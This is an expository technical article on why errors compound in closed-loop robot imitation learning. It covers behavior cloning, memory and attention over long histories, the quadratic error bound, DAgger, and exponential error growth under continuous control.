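# Compounding errors in closed-loop imitation learning, and what memory and attention over long histories do to them

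## How a copied policy acts and what it remembers

Imitation learning programs a machine by example. A person, the expert, performs a task many times, usually by steering a robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the commands. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the recordings. The policy is a function that maps what the robot observes to its next action. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to write down the physics of the task, and a few recordings can be enough. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao, Kumar and colleagues trained a pair of cheap robot arms on tasks such as opening a condiment cup and slotting in a battery. The arms succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time after about ten minutes of demonstrations.

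The method's weakness is that the recordings show situations the expert got into, while the robot must act in situations its own actions create. A small error can put it somewhere no recording covers, where larger errors are likely. Giving the policy a memory helps with some tasks but complicates this problem, because the memory also stores the robot's own mistakes.

A robot might have to put exactly two spoonfuls of sugar in a cup of coffee and then press a button. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, includes a similar task in which the robot must add the number of sugar cubes given in the instruction, stop, and press a button.

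### Behavior cloning and the closed loop

Behavior cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. At each time step $t$ the computer stores an observation $o_t$ (camera images and the positions of the arm's joints) and the expert's action $a_t$ (the joint positions to aim for next). Zhao and colleagues stored such pairs 50 times a second. Training is then ordinary supervised learning, with the observation as input and the action as the correct answer. In the form that Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give for a policy without memory, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the recorded actions most probable, which is the same as minimizing the loss

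$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t).$$

If the policy outputs one best guess with bell-shaped noise of fixed width around it, maximizing the likelihood of the expert's actions is equivalent to minimizing the squared distance between the guess and the expert's action. The loss compares only actions, so it has no term for objects in the task such as sugar, cups or buttons.

There are two ways to test the policy, and their results can disagree. One is to hold back some demonstrations, feed their observations to the policy and measure how far its predictions are from the expert's actions. Lazzati and colleagues compute this validation error only to aid analysis, not as a proxy for task success, because the next observation in a recording is fixed. If the policy's prediction would move the spoon half a centimeter too far to the left, the validation error goes up slightly, but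 the next image is still the expert's, with the spoon where it should be.

The other test is to let the robot act. In closed loop, the policy's action determines what it observes next, and one such run is called a rollout. The half-centimeter error now carries over to the next step. The spoon catches the rim of the cup, some sugar lands on the table, and the next image shows a tilted spoon and a white spill that appear in no demonstration. The policy must still output an action, with little guidance from its training. Researchers call the mismatch between training and rollout situations distribution shift, and the resulting growth of error over the rollout compounding error. In the worst case, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. Often the policy departs from the expert's path gradually, which is called drift. There can also be a cascading failure, where the caught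 spoon leads to a spill and the spill to a bad grasp, until the task is lost.

Zhao and colleagues followed the usual practice of deploying the version of the policy with the lowest validation loss, and they named compounding error as the main challenge after deployment. In their tasks, an error of a few millimeters could cause failure. The same error would not matter in a task with more slack, such as dropping a cube into a wide bowl.

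### When the current image is not enough

Suppose the expert always adds two spoonfuls of sugar, and the sugar dissolves at once, so that an empty spoon above the cup looks the same after the first spoonful as after the second. Each demonstration then contains this view twice. The expert goes back to the sugar bowl the first time, and puts the spoon down and presses the button the second time. A policy that receives only the current image minimizes its loss by giving each action a probability of one half. In closed loop, it stops after one spoonful in half of all runs, after two in a quarter, and after three or more in the remaining quarter. Three quarters of the runs therefore fail, even though the average is two spoonfuls, as in the demonstrations.

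More data would not help, because a memoryless policy that stops at this view with probability $p$ succeeds with probability $(1-p)p$, which is at most one quarter.

This is partial observability, meaning that the observation leaves out part of the state on which the right action depends. *Chronos* (2026) states the condition formally. Two histories $H_t$ and $H'_t$, each containing everything observed up to time $t$, end in the same observation, $o_t = o'_t$, but the expert's actions differ, $\pi^*(H_t) \neq \pi^*(H'_t)$. No function of the current observation alone can then reproduce the expert. Dissolving sugar is one of many causes. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also lists a robot arm that blocks the camera's view, the stage a task has reached, and the demonstrator's private preferences.

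That last item concerns the expert more than the cup. A Markovian expert chooses an action from the current state alone, while a non-Markovian expert also uses the past or a private plan. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that human demonstrators are inevitably non-Markovian, because even when they try not to be, they draw on earlier events that the robot's sensors never recorded. So a policy may lack information it needs to copy a person even when the task itself doesn't require memory.

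Robot experiments support the sugar arithmetic, at least qualitatively. In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot had to put two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then press a button. Policies that used only the current observation sometimes pressed it after one handful. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a related task in which each run starts with an arbitrary number of marshmallows already in the target bowl, so even a perfect count of its contents would not reveal how many scoops the robot had made. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 15 tasks built around similar decision points, where similar views call for different actions depending on earlier events, and reports substantial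 limitations in existing policies.

### What a history-conditioned policy receives

The direct remedy is to give the policy past observations as well as the current one. A history-conditioned policy has the form $\pi(a_t \mid o_{t-C+1}, \dots, o_t)$, where $C$, the context length, is the number of time steps it receives. Some designs also include past actions. If the context covers both spoonfuls, the two identical views of the empty spoon have different histories, so the policy can in principle tell them apart.

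A long history makes the input very large. Sobol Mark and colleagues' robot has four cameras and runs at 50 steps a second, so 20 seconds of work yields 1,000 time steps and 4,000 images. Engineers therefore often keep only some of the history, such as frames at regular intervals. Torne and colleagues used 16 time steps with a spacing chosen for each task, and Agarwal and colleagues used 92 for their marshmallow task. Both histories are unusually long. Zeng and colleagues note that widely deployed policies often receive only the last one or two frames, and at 50 frames a second, neighboring frames are 20 milliseconds apart.

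Policies use such short contexts partly to save computation, but longer contexts have also made policies perform worse. Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) show the difficulty in *Workspace Models* with a toy problem that has no images. An agent starts at 0 on a line and must be at either +1 or −1 at step $L$. The correct goal appears once, at a random step, so the agent needs an observation history of $L$ steps to be sure of including it. When they trained policies on full histories, success fell as $L$ grew, and the gain from adding demonstrations seemed to level off. The goal was always in the input, but learning to use it became harder as the number of irrelevant steps grew.

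### Acting in chunks

Most current robot policies output more than one action at a time. Zhao and colleagues introduced action chunking to robotics, in which the policy takes an observation and predicts a chunk of the next $H$ actions, written $\pi(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1} \mid o_t)$. The robot may carry out the whole chunk or only its first part before the policy receives a new observation. The number of actions it carries out is the execution horizon, and during them the robot runs open loop, with no correction from the cameras. At 50 steps a second, a chunk of 50 actions lasts one second, perhaps enough to carry the spoon from the bowl to the cup. If the spoon slips after a tenth of a second and the robot executes the full chunk, the arm keeps moving to the cup without correcting for the slip.

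A long execution horizon thus slows the policy's reactions, but it also means fewer decisions per task and coherent motion within each chunk. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied the horizon in *Diffusion Policy* and found that eight steps worked best on most of the tasks they tried, while shorter and longer horizons did worse. Researchers disagree about why longer chunks help. One possible explanation is that they make up for missing memory.

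Many of the experiments on long histories use diffusion policies, which Chi and colleagues proposed. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and turns them into an action sequence through repeated small corrections. A neural network computes each correction from the current version of the sequence and the observations. Because the starting numbers differ each time, the policy can produce different ways of doing a task, such as reaching around a cup from the left or from the right, whereas a policy that averaged the two would steer into the cup.

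### Attention as retrieval

A policy with 1,000 stored time steps needs some way of getting from them to the next action. The usual one is attention, the operation on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, now the standard network for language models and common in robotics. It works like a lookup in which every entry matches to some degree. From the current observation the network computes a list of numbers called the query, $q_t$. From each stored item $i$ it computes a key $k_i$, which serves for matching, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content to pass on. The match is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$ to keep the numbers in a workable range. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

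$$c_t = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Training determines how the policy computes queries, keys and values. Ideally, when the spoon is empty above the cup, the query matches the keys from moments when sugar fell into the cup.

This is dense attention, which never gives an item a weight of exactly zero. In a long memory, the small weights on irrelevant items could add up. Suppose two stored frames show sugar falling into the cup and score 5, while every other frame scores 0. In a memory of ten frames, those two get 97 percent of the weight. In a memory of 1,000 frames, they get 23 percent, and the other 77 percent goes to frames irrelevant to the count. A trained network can counter this by learning larger gaps between scores, and Vaswani and colleagues used several attention operations in parallel partly because averaging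 blurs detail. Top-$k$ attention is a blunter fix that includes only the $k$ best-scoring items in the sum.

### Three kinds of memory

Current policy designs differ in what they remember. Suppose the robot's first scoop comes up empty, so it has to scoop again to get sugar into the cup.

A policy that takes raw history as input keeps everything, including the empty scoop, so its input no longer resembles a clean demonstration. The network also has to determine which parts of the history matter for the count.

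Compressed memory replaces the full history with a smaller representation. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that it recomputes at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. *Remember what you did?* (2026) uses a learned module to condense the robot's past actions, and success rose from 0 to 70 percent. Other systems have a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, write a running summary such as "one spoonful added". A good summary leaves out a scoop that came up empty, but it may also leave out where the robot put the spoon, which later steps cannot recover.

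Selective retrieval keeps only a few of the original frames. For a scoop-counting task, *MemER* (2025) prompts a vision-language model to pick recent frames with a good view of a completed scoop. Sobol Mark and colleagues use a similar method, calling the selected frames keyframes, and explain it with the example of a robot spooning sugar. If the robot misses several times, its history looks quite unlike any demonstration, although the state of the task is the same. Keeping only keyframes of successful spoonfuls makes the two histories look alike again. The method depends on selecting the right frames. In their marshmallow trials, the vision-language model occasionally mistook an empty-handed drop for a real one, and the robot pressed the button too early.

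Experiments on real robots show that policies can fail both with and without history. In tasks that included one requiring two scoops, Torne and colleagues saw policies without history make the wrong high-level decisions, such as miscounting scoops, while policies given plain history tended to fail at grasping and placing. Sobol Mark and colleagues' history-conditioned robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with nothing in its gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

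Researchers explain these failures differently. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, argue that the policy's errors accumulate in its memory and affect later actions, so more memory can increase drift. Sobol Mark and colleagues blame training sets that contain too few of the histories a robot will produce. Agarwal and colleagues find that plain long histories are much less fragile than commonly thought, given enough data and a suitable network. In all three accounts, the policy's history contains both facts it needs and traces of its own mistakes. Which of these affects the next action more, and under what conditions?

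## Why small errors can grow with the square of the task's length

Errors can compound even in a policy that needs no memory, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow in that case. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. They assume the policy sees the full state at every step, but the argument also applies to policies that receive a history.

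### From an error rate to a total cost

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, a step costs 1 if the policy's action is wrong and 0 otherwise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Held-out demonstrations can give an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

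$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

To see where the square comes from, let the expert and the policy start in the same state and meet the same chance events, and assume the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Their runs are identical until the first step at which they choose different actions. Up to that point the policy is in the expert's states, so its error rate there is known. If $\varepsilon_s$ is the chance of a disagreement at step $s$ of the expert's run, the chance of at least one disagreement by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. After a disagreement the policy may be anywhere, and $\varepsilon$ gives no information about how it acts, so the proof charges it the full cost of 1 for every remaining step. Adding up over the run,

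$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\varepsilon_s \le T\sum_{s=1}^{T}\varepsilon_s = T^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound contains two factors of $T$ because the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the double sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the bound.

Suppose a policy has $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so it agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time, but its first mistake leaves it wrong at every later step. The chance that it is wrong at step $t$ is then $1 - 0.999^t$. Over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9, compared with 0.1 if the policy recovered from each mistake immediately.

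| Steps in the task | Wrong steps, each mistake repaired at once | Wrong steps, first mistake permanent | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

When mistakes are permanent, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the expected number of wrong steps. By 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, because a run cannot contain more wrong steps than it has steps. The wrong steps are concentrated in a few runs. About 90 percent of the 100-step runs contain no mistake, while the others are wrong for about 51 steps on average.

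Ross and Bagnell constructed a task in which the quadratic growth occurs, so nobody can improve the bound using $\varepsilon$ alone. But Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, point out that a learner could match the expert in this task after a single demonstration. They describe a harder task with $|S|$ states, for which the learner has $N$ demonstrations. At each step, there is a chance of about $|S|/N$ that the learner is in a state where it has never seen what the expert does at that point in the task. If a wrong action there can't be undone, the chance of having failed by step $t$ is about $|S|t/N$, and the total cost is of order $|S|T^2/N$. In the worst case no algorithm can beat this rate, even if it can question the expert during training. A learner that knows exactly how actions change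 the state can plan its way back from a mistake, which lowers the growth to $T^{3/2}$.

All of these results cap the cost of a step at 1. In continuous control, the size of the error itself can grow exponentially.

### Recoverable mistakes and DAgger

The proof assumes the worst about everything after the first mistake, so a tighter bound needs a measure of how bad a mistake is. Ross and colleagues use a number $u$, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the spoon catches the rim of the cup and the expert could free it in three steps, $u$ is about 3. If the cup tips over and the coffee is gone, $u$ is about the number of steps left in the task.

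Their second theorem concerns a policy whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the states that the policy itself reaches. Its total cost satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses a series of runs in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the task. With $t = 0$ the expert does everything, and with $t = T$ the policy does. Moving the handover one step later replaces a single expert action with the policy's action. This adds nothing to the expected cost if the two agree, and at most $u$ if they do not. The handover moves $T$ times, and the average chance of disagreement is $\varepsilon$, so the total increase is at most $uT\varepsilon$. This bound is linear in $T$ when $u$ is a small constant, and grows quadratically when $u$ is close to $T$.

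Behavior cloning does not meet the theorem's condition, because it makes the error small on the expert's states and may leave it large on the policy's own. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to get training data from the policy's own states:

1. The expert performs the task, and a learning algorithm fits a first policy to the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, while a computer records the states it reaches.
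3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there. The policy stays in control, so nothing carries out the expert's actions.
4. The newly labeled states join all the earlier data, and the algorithm fits a new policy to the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a number of rounds, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

In one variant, the expert controls some of the steps in the early rounds, because a poor first policy would otherwise fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

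The guarantee for DAgger comes from the theory of online learning, which studies algorithms that must make each choice before seeing the next batch of data. Each new policy is the best fit to all earlier batches. With a strongly convex loss, a learner that chooses policies this way does nearly as well on average, over many rounds, as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Each new batch consists of states that the current policy reached, so if the average error on new batches is low, at least one of the policies has a low error on its own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the policies has a total cost of at most $J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the data collected.

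That error may be large if no policy available to the algorithm can handle all the collected states. The formal conditions are also narrow. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that they cover approaches such as linear predictors and kernel methods, but that DAgger often works well even when the conditions aren't met.

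Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a floating track that the kart can fall off. A linear controller, trained on a person's driving, set the steering angle five times a second from a small version of the screen image. More laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovery. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* reports three to four failures per lap for the cloned policy. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

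In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often got Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so no demonstration showed how to escape that position. DAgger's policies reached the same position in the early rounds, received the expert's labels for it and learned to escape. They covered about 3,000 units per stage, out of a full length of 4,200 to 4,300, while the cloned policy stopped improving with more demonstrations.

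In both games, cloning failed because the demonstrations did not include certain states, and those states were still missing when more demonstrations of the same kind were added. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the policies were linear, and a modern network might have extrapolated better from the same demonstrations.

### When a fixed set of demonstrations is enough

DAgger needs an expert on call, which is often impractical with people, who must choose actions quickly without feeling their effects. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) therefore ask in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* when a fixed set of demonstrations is enough. They distinguish three regimes, based on whether the policy class (the set of policies the learning algorithm can produce) contains the expert and whether the expert visits the states that the learned policy will reach.

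In the Easy regime, the policy class contains the expert's policy, so with enough data $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and so does $T^2\varepsilon$. Engineers then need only a flexible network and more demonstrations.

In the Hard regime, the policy class does not contain the expert, so some error always remains. The learned policy also reaches states that the expert never visits, and the data contain no information about how to recover from them. Spencer and colleagues conclude that quadratic growth is unavoidable in this regime without further access to the expert.

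The Goldilocks regime is in between. The class does not contain the expert, but the expert visits every state that the policy reaches, if only rarely. Let $r$ be the largest factor by which any state is more common in the policy's runs than in the expert's. The policy's error rate on its own states is then at most $r\varepsilon$, and the recoverability theorem gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(r\,uT\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon).$$

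For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 100$, $u = 3$ and $r = 5$, the bound is 1.5 instead of 10. For $r = 50$, the first term is 15, so the quadratic bound of 10 is tighter.

In this regime Spencer and colleagues can prove a linear bound without new labels and without the factor $r$. Their method, ALICE, runs the policy in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then gives more weight to demonstrations that resemble those states. They could not show its advantage on seven standard control tasks, because plain cloning with 25 demonstrations per task already came close to the expert on most of them. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure must walk, cloning scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. They place these benchmarks in the Easy regime and argue that they don't capture the compounding errors people see on real robots. They suspect that many of these real cases belong to the Goldilocks regime.

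### Cloning without a penalty for length

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra found that earlier analyses were too pessimistic even about the Easy regime. They prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss, $L(\pi)$ from the previous section, can avoid any dependence on the task's length.

The key quantity is $\rho$, the chance that a run contains at least one disagreement with the expert. The classical bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ comes from multiplying two limits, since $\rho$ is at most $T\varepsilon$ and a run with a disagreement does at most $T$ worse than the expert. The limit on $\rho$ can be very loose. With the same average error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, $\rho$ is 0.1 if every mistake falls in a different run, but only 0.001 if one run in a thousand is wrong from start to finish and the rest have no mistakes.

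Foster and colleagues avoid this step by treating each demonstration as one sample from the expert's distribution over whole trajectories. Minimizing the logarithmic loss is then maximum likelihood estimation of that distribution, and its error, measured as a squared Hellinger distance, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. This error controls $\rho$ directly. It also makes no difference whether one computes $\rho$ along the expert's runs or the policy's, since the two coincide until the first disagreement, so there is no penalty for passing from training states to rollout states. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the policy's shortfall in expected reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

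$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, $R$ is 1 and the length of the task drops out. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall is linear in $T$.

The result assumes that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert, that the expert is deterministic, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most practical networks do. If the policy can have separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, and the rate is again quadratic when rewards are earned at every step. This reconciles the result with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound.

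The other two assumptions are harder to justify when a robot copies a person. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as $T^2$. Zeng and colleagues describe human demonstrators who act on events that no sensor recorded, and their actions appear random given the policy's inputs. If the policy class does not contain the expert, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that the guarantee for the logarithmic loss worsens with the task's length. Foster and colleagues' guarantee stays independent of length only if some policy in the class comes close to the expert over whole trajectories, which is stricter than requiring a low error per step.

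Under their assumptions, querying the expert during training cannot improve the general rate either. They still expect it to help with some problems, such as those where correcting a mistake is much easier to learn than avoiding it.

Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, so that its policy class was sure to contain the expert's policy. In Walker2d and the Atari game Beamrider, they varied the length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled total reward to a fixed range. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow appreciably with length, and in Beamrider it shrank. In a third task, a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the shortfall did grow with length. The expert network's weights grew too, which they take as a sign that longer sequences require a more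 complex policy. The errors grew because the policy was harder to learn, a different cause from the one in Ross and Bagnell's proof.

### When the state is the whole history

In the bracket task, the input to the network is everything written so far. A robot's history can serve as a state in the same way. Define

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The derivation of the quadratic bound allows a state to contain anything, including the full history. The lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) state the bound for policies that take all past observations and actions as input, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* treats a language model as a policy whose state is the text so far. When states are histories, the bound is still $T^2\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's histories.

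Memory can make $\varepsilon$ much smaller. In the coffee task, a memoryless policy that always acts the same way at the two identical views is wrong at one of them, so its error rate over 100 steps is at least 0.01. This lower limit doesn't apply to a policy that takes the history as input. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, memory can bring the expert into the policy class. The draft textbook describes a small drone that learned with DAgger to fly between trees in a forest. Its failures came largely from having no memory. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

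However, a policy's history still contains a mistake after the robot has corrected it. Suppose the spoon catches the rim and the robot frees it ten steps later. The mistake is then over for a policy that receives only the current image, because the view matches the demonstrations again. A policy with a context length of $C$ steps keeps receiving frames of the caught spoon until the last of them drops out of the window, and a policy that keeps everything receives them until the end of the run. If the spoon never caught in a demonstration, the expert produced none of these histories, and the ratio $r$ is infinite. The number $u$ has not changed, since the expert could finish the task from here as easily as before. The cloned policy can therefore have no guarantee better than the quadratic one even when the task is quite forgiving. The network may generalize well to such histories, but the theory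 does not guarantee it.

Vodrahalli's notes contain a puzzle in which this kind of contamination is complete. At each step the learner sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. The first correct answer is the digit shown. After that, the correct answer is 1 if the digit shown differs from the previous correct answer, and 0 if they are the same. In the demonstrations the previous answer is always correct, so a policy that compares the picture with its own previous answer has no error at all on the expert's histories. But suppose it once presses the wrong button by accident. From then on, following the rule perfectly gives the wrong answer every time, until a second accident puts it right. If accidents happen independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong answers is

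$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work by Kääriäinen on sequence prediction. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$ it gives about 4.7, nearly as many as when the first mistake is permanent.

The puzzle can also be solved in a way that keeps errors from compounding. The correct answer at any step depends only on whether the number of 1s shown so far is odd or even. A policy that remembered all the pictures and ignored its own answers would recover on the step after an accidental error, because its answers don't affect the pictures. This policy needs a longer memory than the first but drifts less. Robots can seldom fully do this, because their actions affect their later camera images.

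For a robot, the damage also depends on how the policy acts while a mistake is in its window. Suppose it errs 5 percent of the time whenever the last $C$ steps include a mistake. It then needs $C$ correct steps in a row to return to a clean history. This takes about 36 steps on average with a window of 20 steps, and about 3,400 with a window of 100, because a new mistake nearly always comes before the old one has left. If the error rate while a mistake is in the window is 1 percent instead, the policy with the 100-step window needs about 173 steps. These figures assume that all past mistakes are equally harmful, which is not true of any real network, but they show how strongly the effect of a long window depends on the error rate after a mistake. The draft textbook suggests reading $T$ in the quadratic bound as the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, in which case a longer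 window can increase $T$.

DAgger lowers this error rate without shortening the window, because the expert labels states whose histories contain the policy's own mistakes. Ross and colleagues used it this way in Mario, where the policy's input included the last four images and the last six actions. They also tested DAgger on handwriting, with a program that read words one letter at a time and used its guess for the previous letter to help with the next. A program that read each letter separately got 82 percent of the letters right. Adding a memory of the previous letter, and always supplying the correct one in training, raised this to 83.6 percent. With DAgger, accuracy rose to 85.5 percent, because the program trained on its own guesses, including the kinds of mistakes it would make in use.

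## Continuous control, where errors can grow exponentially

The bounds in the previous section count the steps at which a policy's action differs from the expert's. This works when actions are discrete, like button presses in a video game. But a policy that outputs joint positions almost never matches the expert exactly, so nearly every step counts as an error and the quadratic bound becomes useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple example in which a learner sees $n$ exact samples of a function with limited slope. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function everywhere, yet the chance that its output is exactly right stays at zero. In continuous control, the size of an error and whether it grows both matter.

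If a robot is 0.001 away from where the expert would be, and each step multiplies this deviation by 1.1, the deviation is about 14 after 100 steps. If each step multiplies it by 0.9 instead, the deviation settles near $0.001/(1-0.9) = 0.01$, even if the policy adds a new error of 0.001 at every step. The factor depends on both the robot and the policy. If the robot alone multiplies a deviation by 0.9, and the policy reacts by pushing another 0.2 of the deviation in the wrong direction, the combined factor is 1.1.

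This arithmetic shows amplification, but it does not prove that imitation learning causes it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially even if deviations die out both when the machine runs on its own and when the expert controls it.

### A stable system, a stable expert and an unstable copy

Control theorists call a system stable when the effects of a disturbance fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this property. Take two runs with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is exponentially stable if there are constants $\kappa \ge 1$ and $\gamma < 1$ such that, for any two runs,

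$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le \kappa\gamma^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \kappa\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\|u_j-u'_j\|.$$

An old difference thus shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, although $\kappa$ allows it to grow at first. A machine is open-loop stable if this holds when the commands are fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable under the expert if the same holds when the expert chooses the commands and $u_t$ is a disturbance added to them.

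The theorem concerns a family of tasks with both kinds of stability. The experts are deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes in the state lead to small, gradual changes in the action. The learner has $n$ demonstrations, does not know how the machine responds to commands, and cannot practice. Some algorithm can bring the error on the expert's states down to the order of $\varepsilon_n$, which now measures the size of the errors, not their frequency. But for every algorithm that returns a smooth, memoryless policy, there is a task in the family of length $T$ on which the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at least

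$$c\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $L$ limits how fast the policy's action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how sharply that rate can change. The policy may add random noise to its actions if the noise has the same distribution in every state. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks as $1/n$, keeping the same bound on a task 100 steps longer takes about 130 times as many demonstrations.

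The result applies to behavior cloning and to any other method that learns only from the demonstrations, even one that is given the cost function. But it is a worst-case result, so errors need not grow exponentially in every task.

### What the demonstrations leave out

The proof rests on two machines that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Let $z$ be the spoon's distance from the cup along its path and $y$ its distance to the side. With one choice of constants, machine A moves according to

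$$y_{t+1} = 1.125\,y_t + 0.1875\,z_t + u_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = 0.75\,z_t - 0.1875\,y_t + v_t,$$

and machine B according to

$$y_{t+1} = -0.969\,y_t + 0.1875\,z_t + u_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = 0.75\,z_t + v_t.$$

Without commands, both machines settle at zero. In machine A, a sideways deviation changes $z$, which then pulls $y$ back.

The demonstrations of this movement start on the path, with $y = 0$. In both machines the expert uses $u = -0.1875z$ to cancel the sideways push from $z$, so $y$ stays at zero and $z$ shrinks by a quarter at each step. The recordings are the same for A and B, and they contain no information about how either expert would respond to a nonzero $y$. The expert for A would add $-1.125y$ to the command, and the expert for B would add $0.969y$, which has the opposite sign.

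A policy that copies the expert on the path must also use $-0.1875z$. In machine A this cancels the very link that made the machine stable. The sideways deviation now depends only on the policy's own response to it, $ay$, for some number $a$ that the demonstrations do not determine:

| Response $a$ | Factor per step in machine A | Factor per step in machine B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.125, right for A | 0 | −2.09 |
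| 0.969, right for B | 2.09 | 0 |
| 0, no response | 1.125 | −0.97 |
| −0.078, the best compromise | 1.047 | −1.047 |

Whatever the policy does, the deviation grows in at least one of the machines. Even with the best compromise, it grows nearly 100-fold over 100 steps. The policy could avoid this by acting differently from the expert on the path, but a smooth policy would then make a substantial error there, which is why the bound is capped.

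A learner could copy these simple on-path commands exactly, so to cause a first deviation, the full construction starts half of the runs in another region, where the right command is a complicated function of the state. The expert's command there takes the machine straight to zero, while the learner's small error leaves it slightly to one side. More demonstrations make this first error smaller, but they never show how to correct it. In principle, a learner that knew the machine's dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilize the machine.

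Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a task of this kind. As training went on, the validation loss of plain behavior cloning fell, but its performance in rollouts got worse. Random commands did better than every learned policy. They caused larger deviations at first, but the machine's stability kept these from accumulating. Diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state, did better than plain cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved them further.

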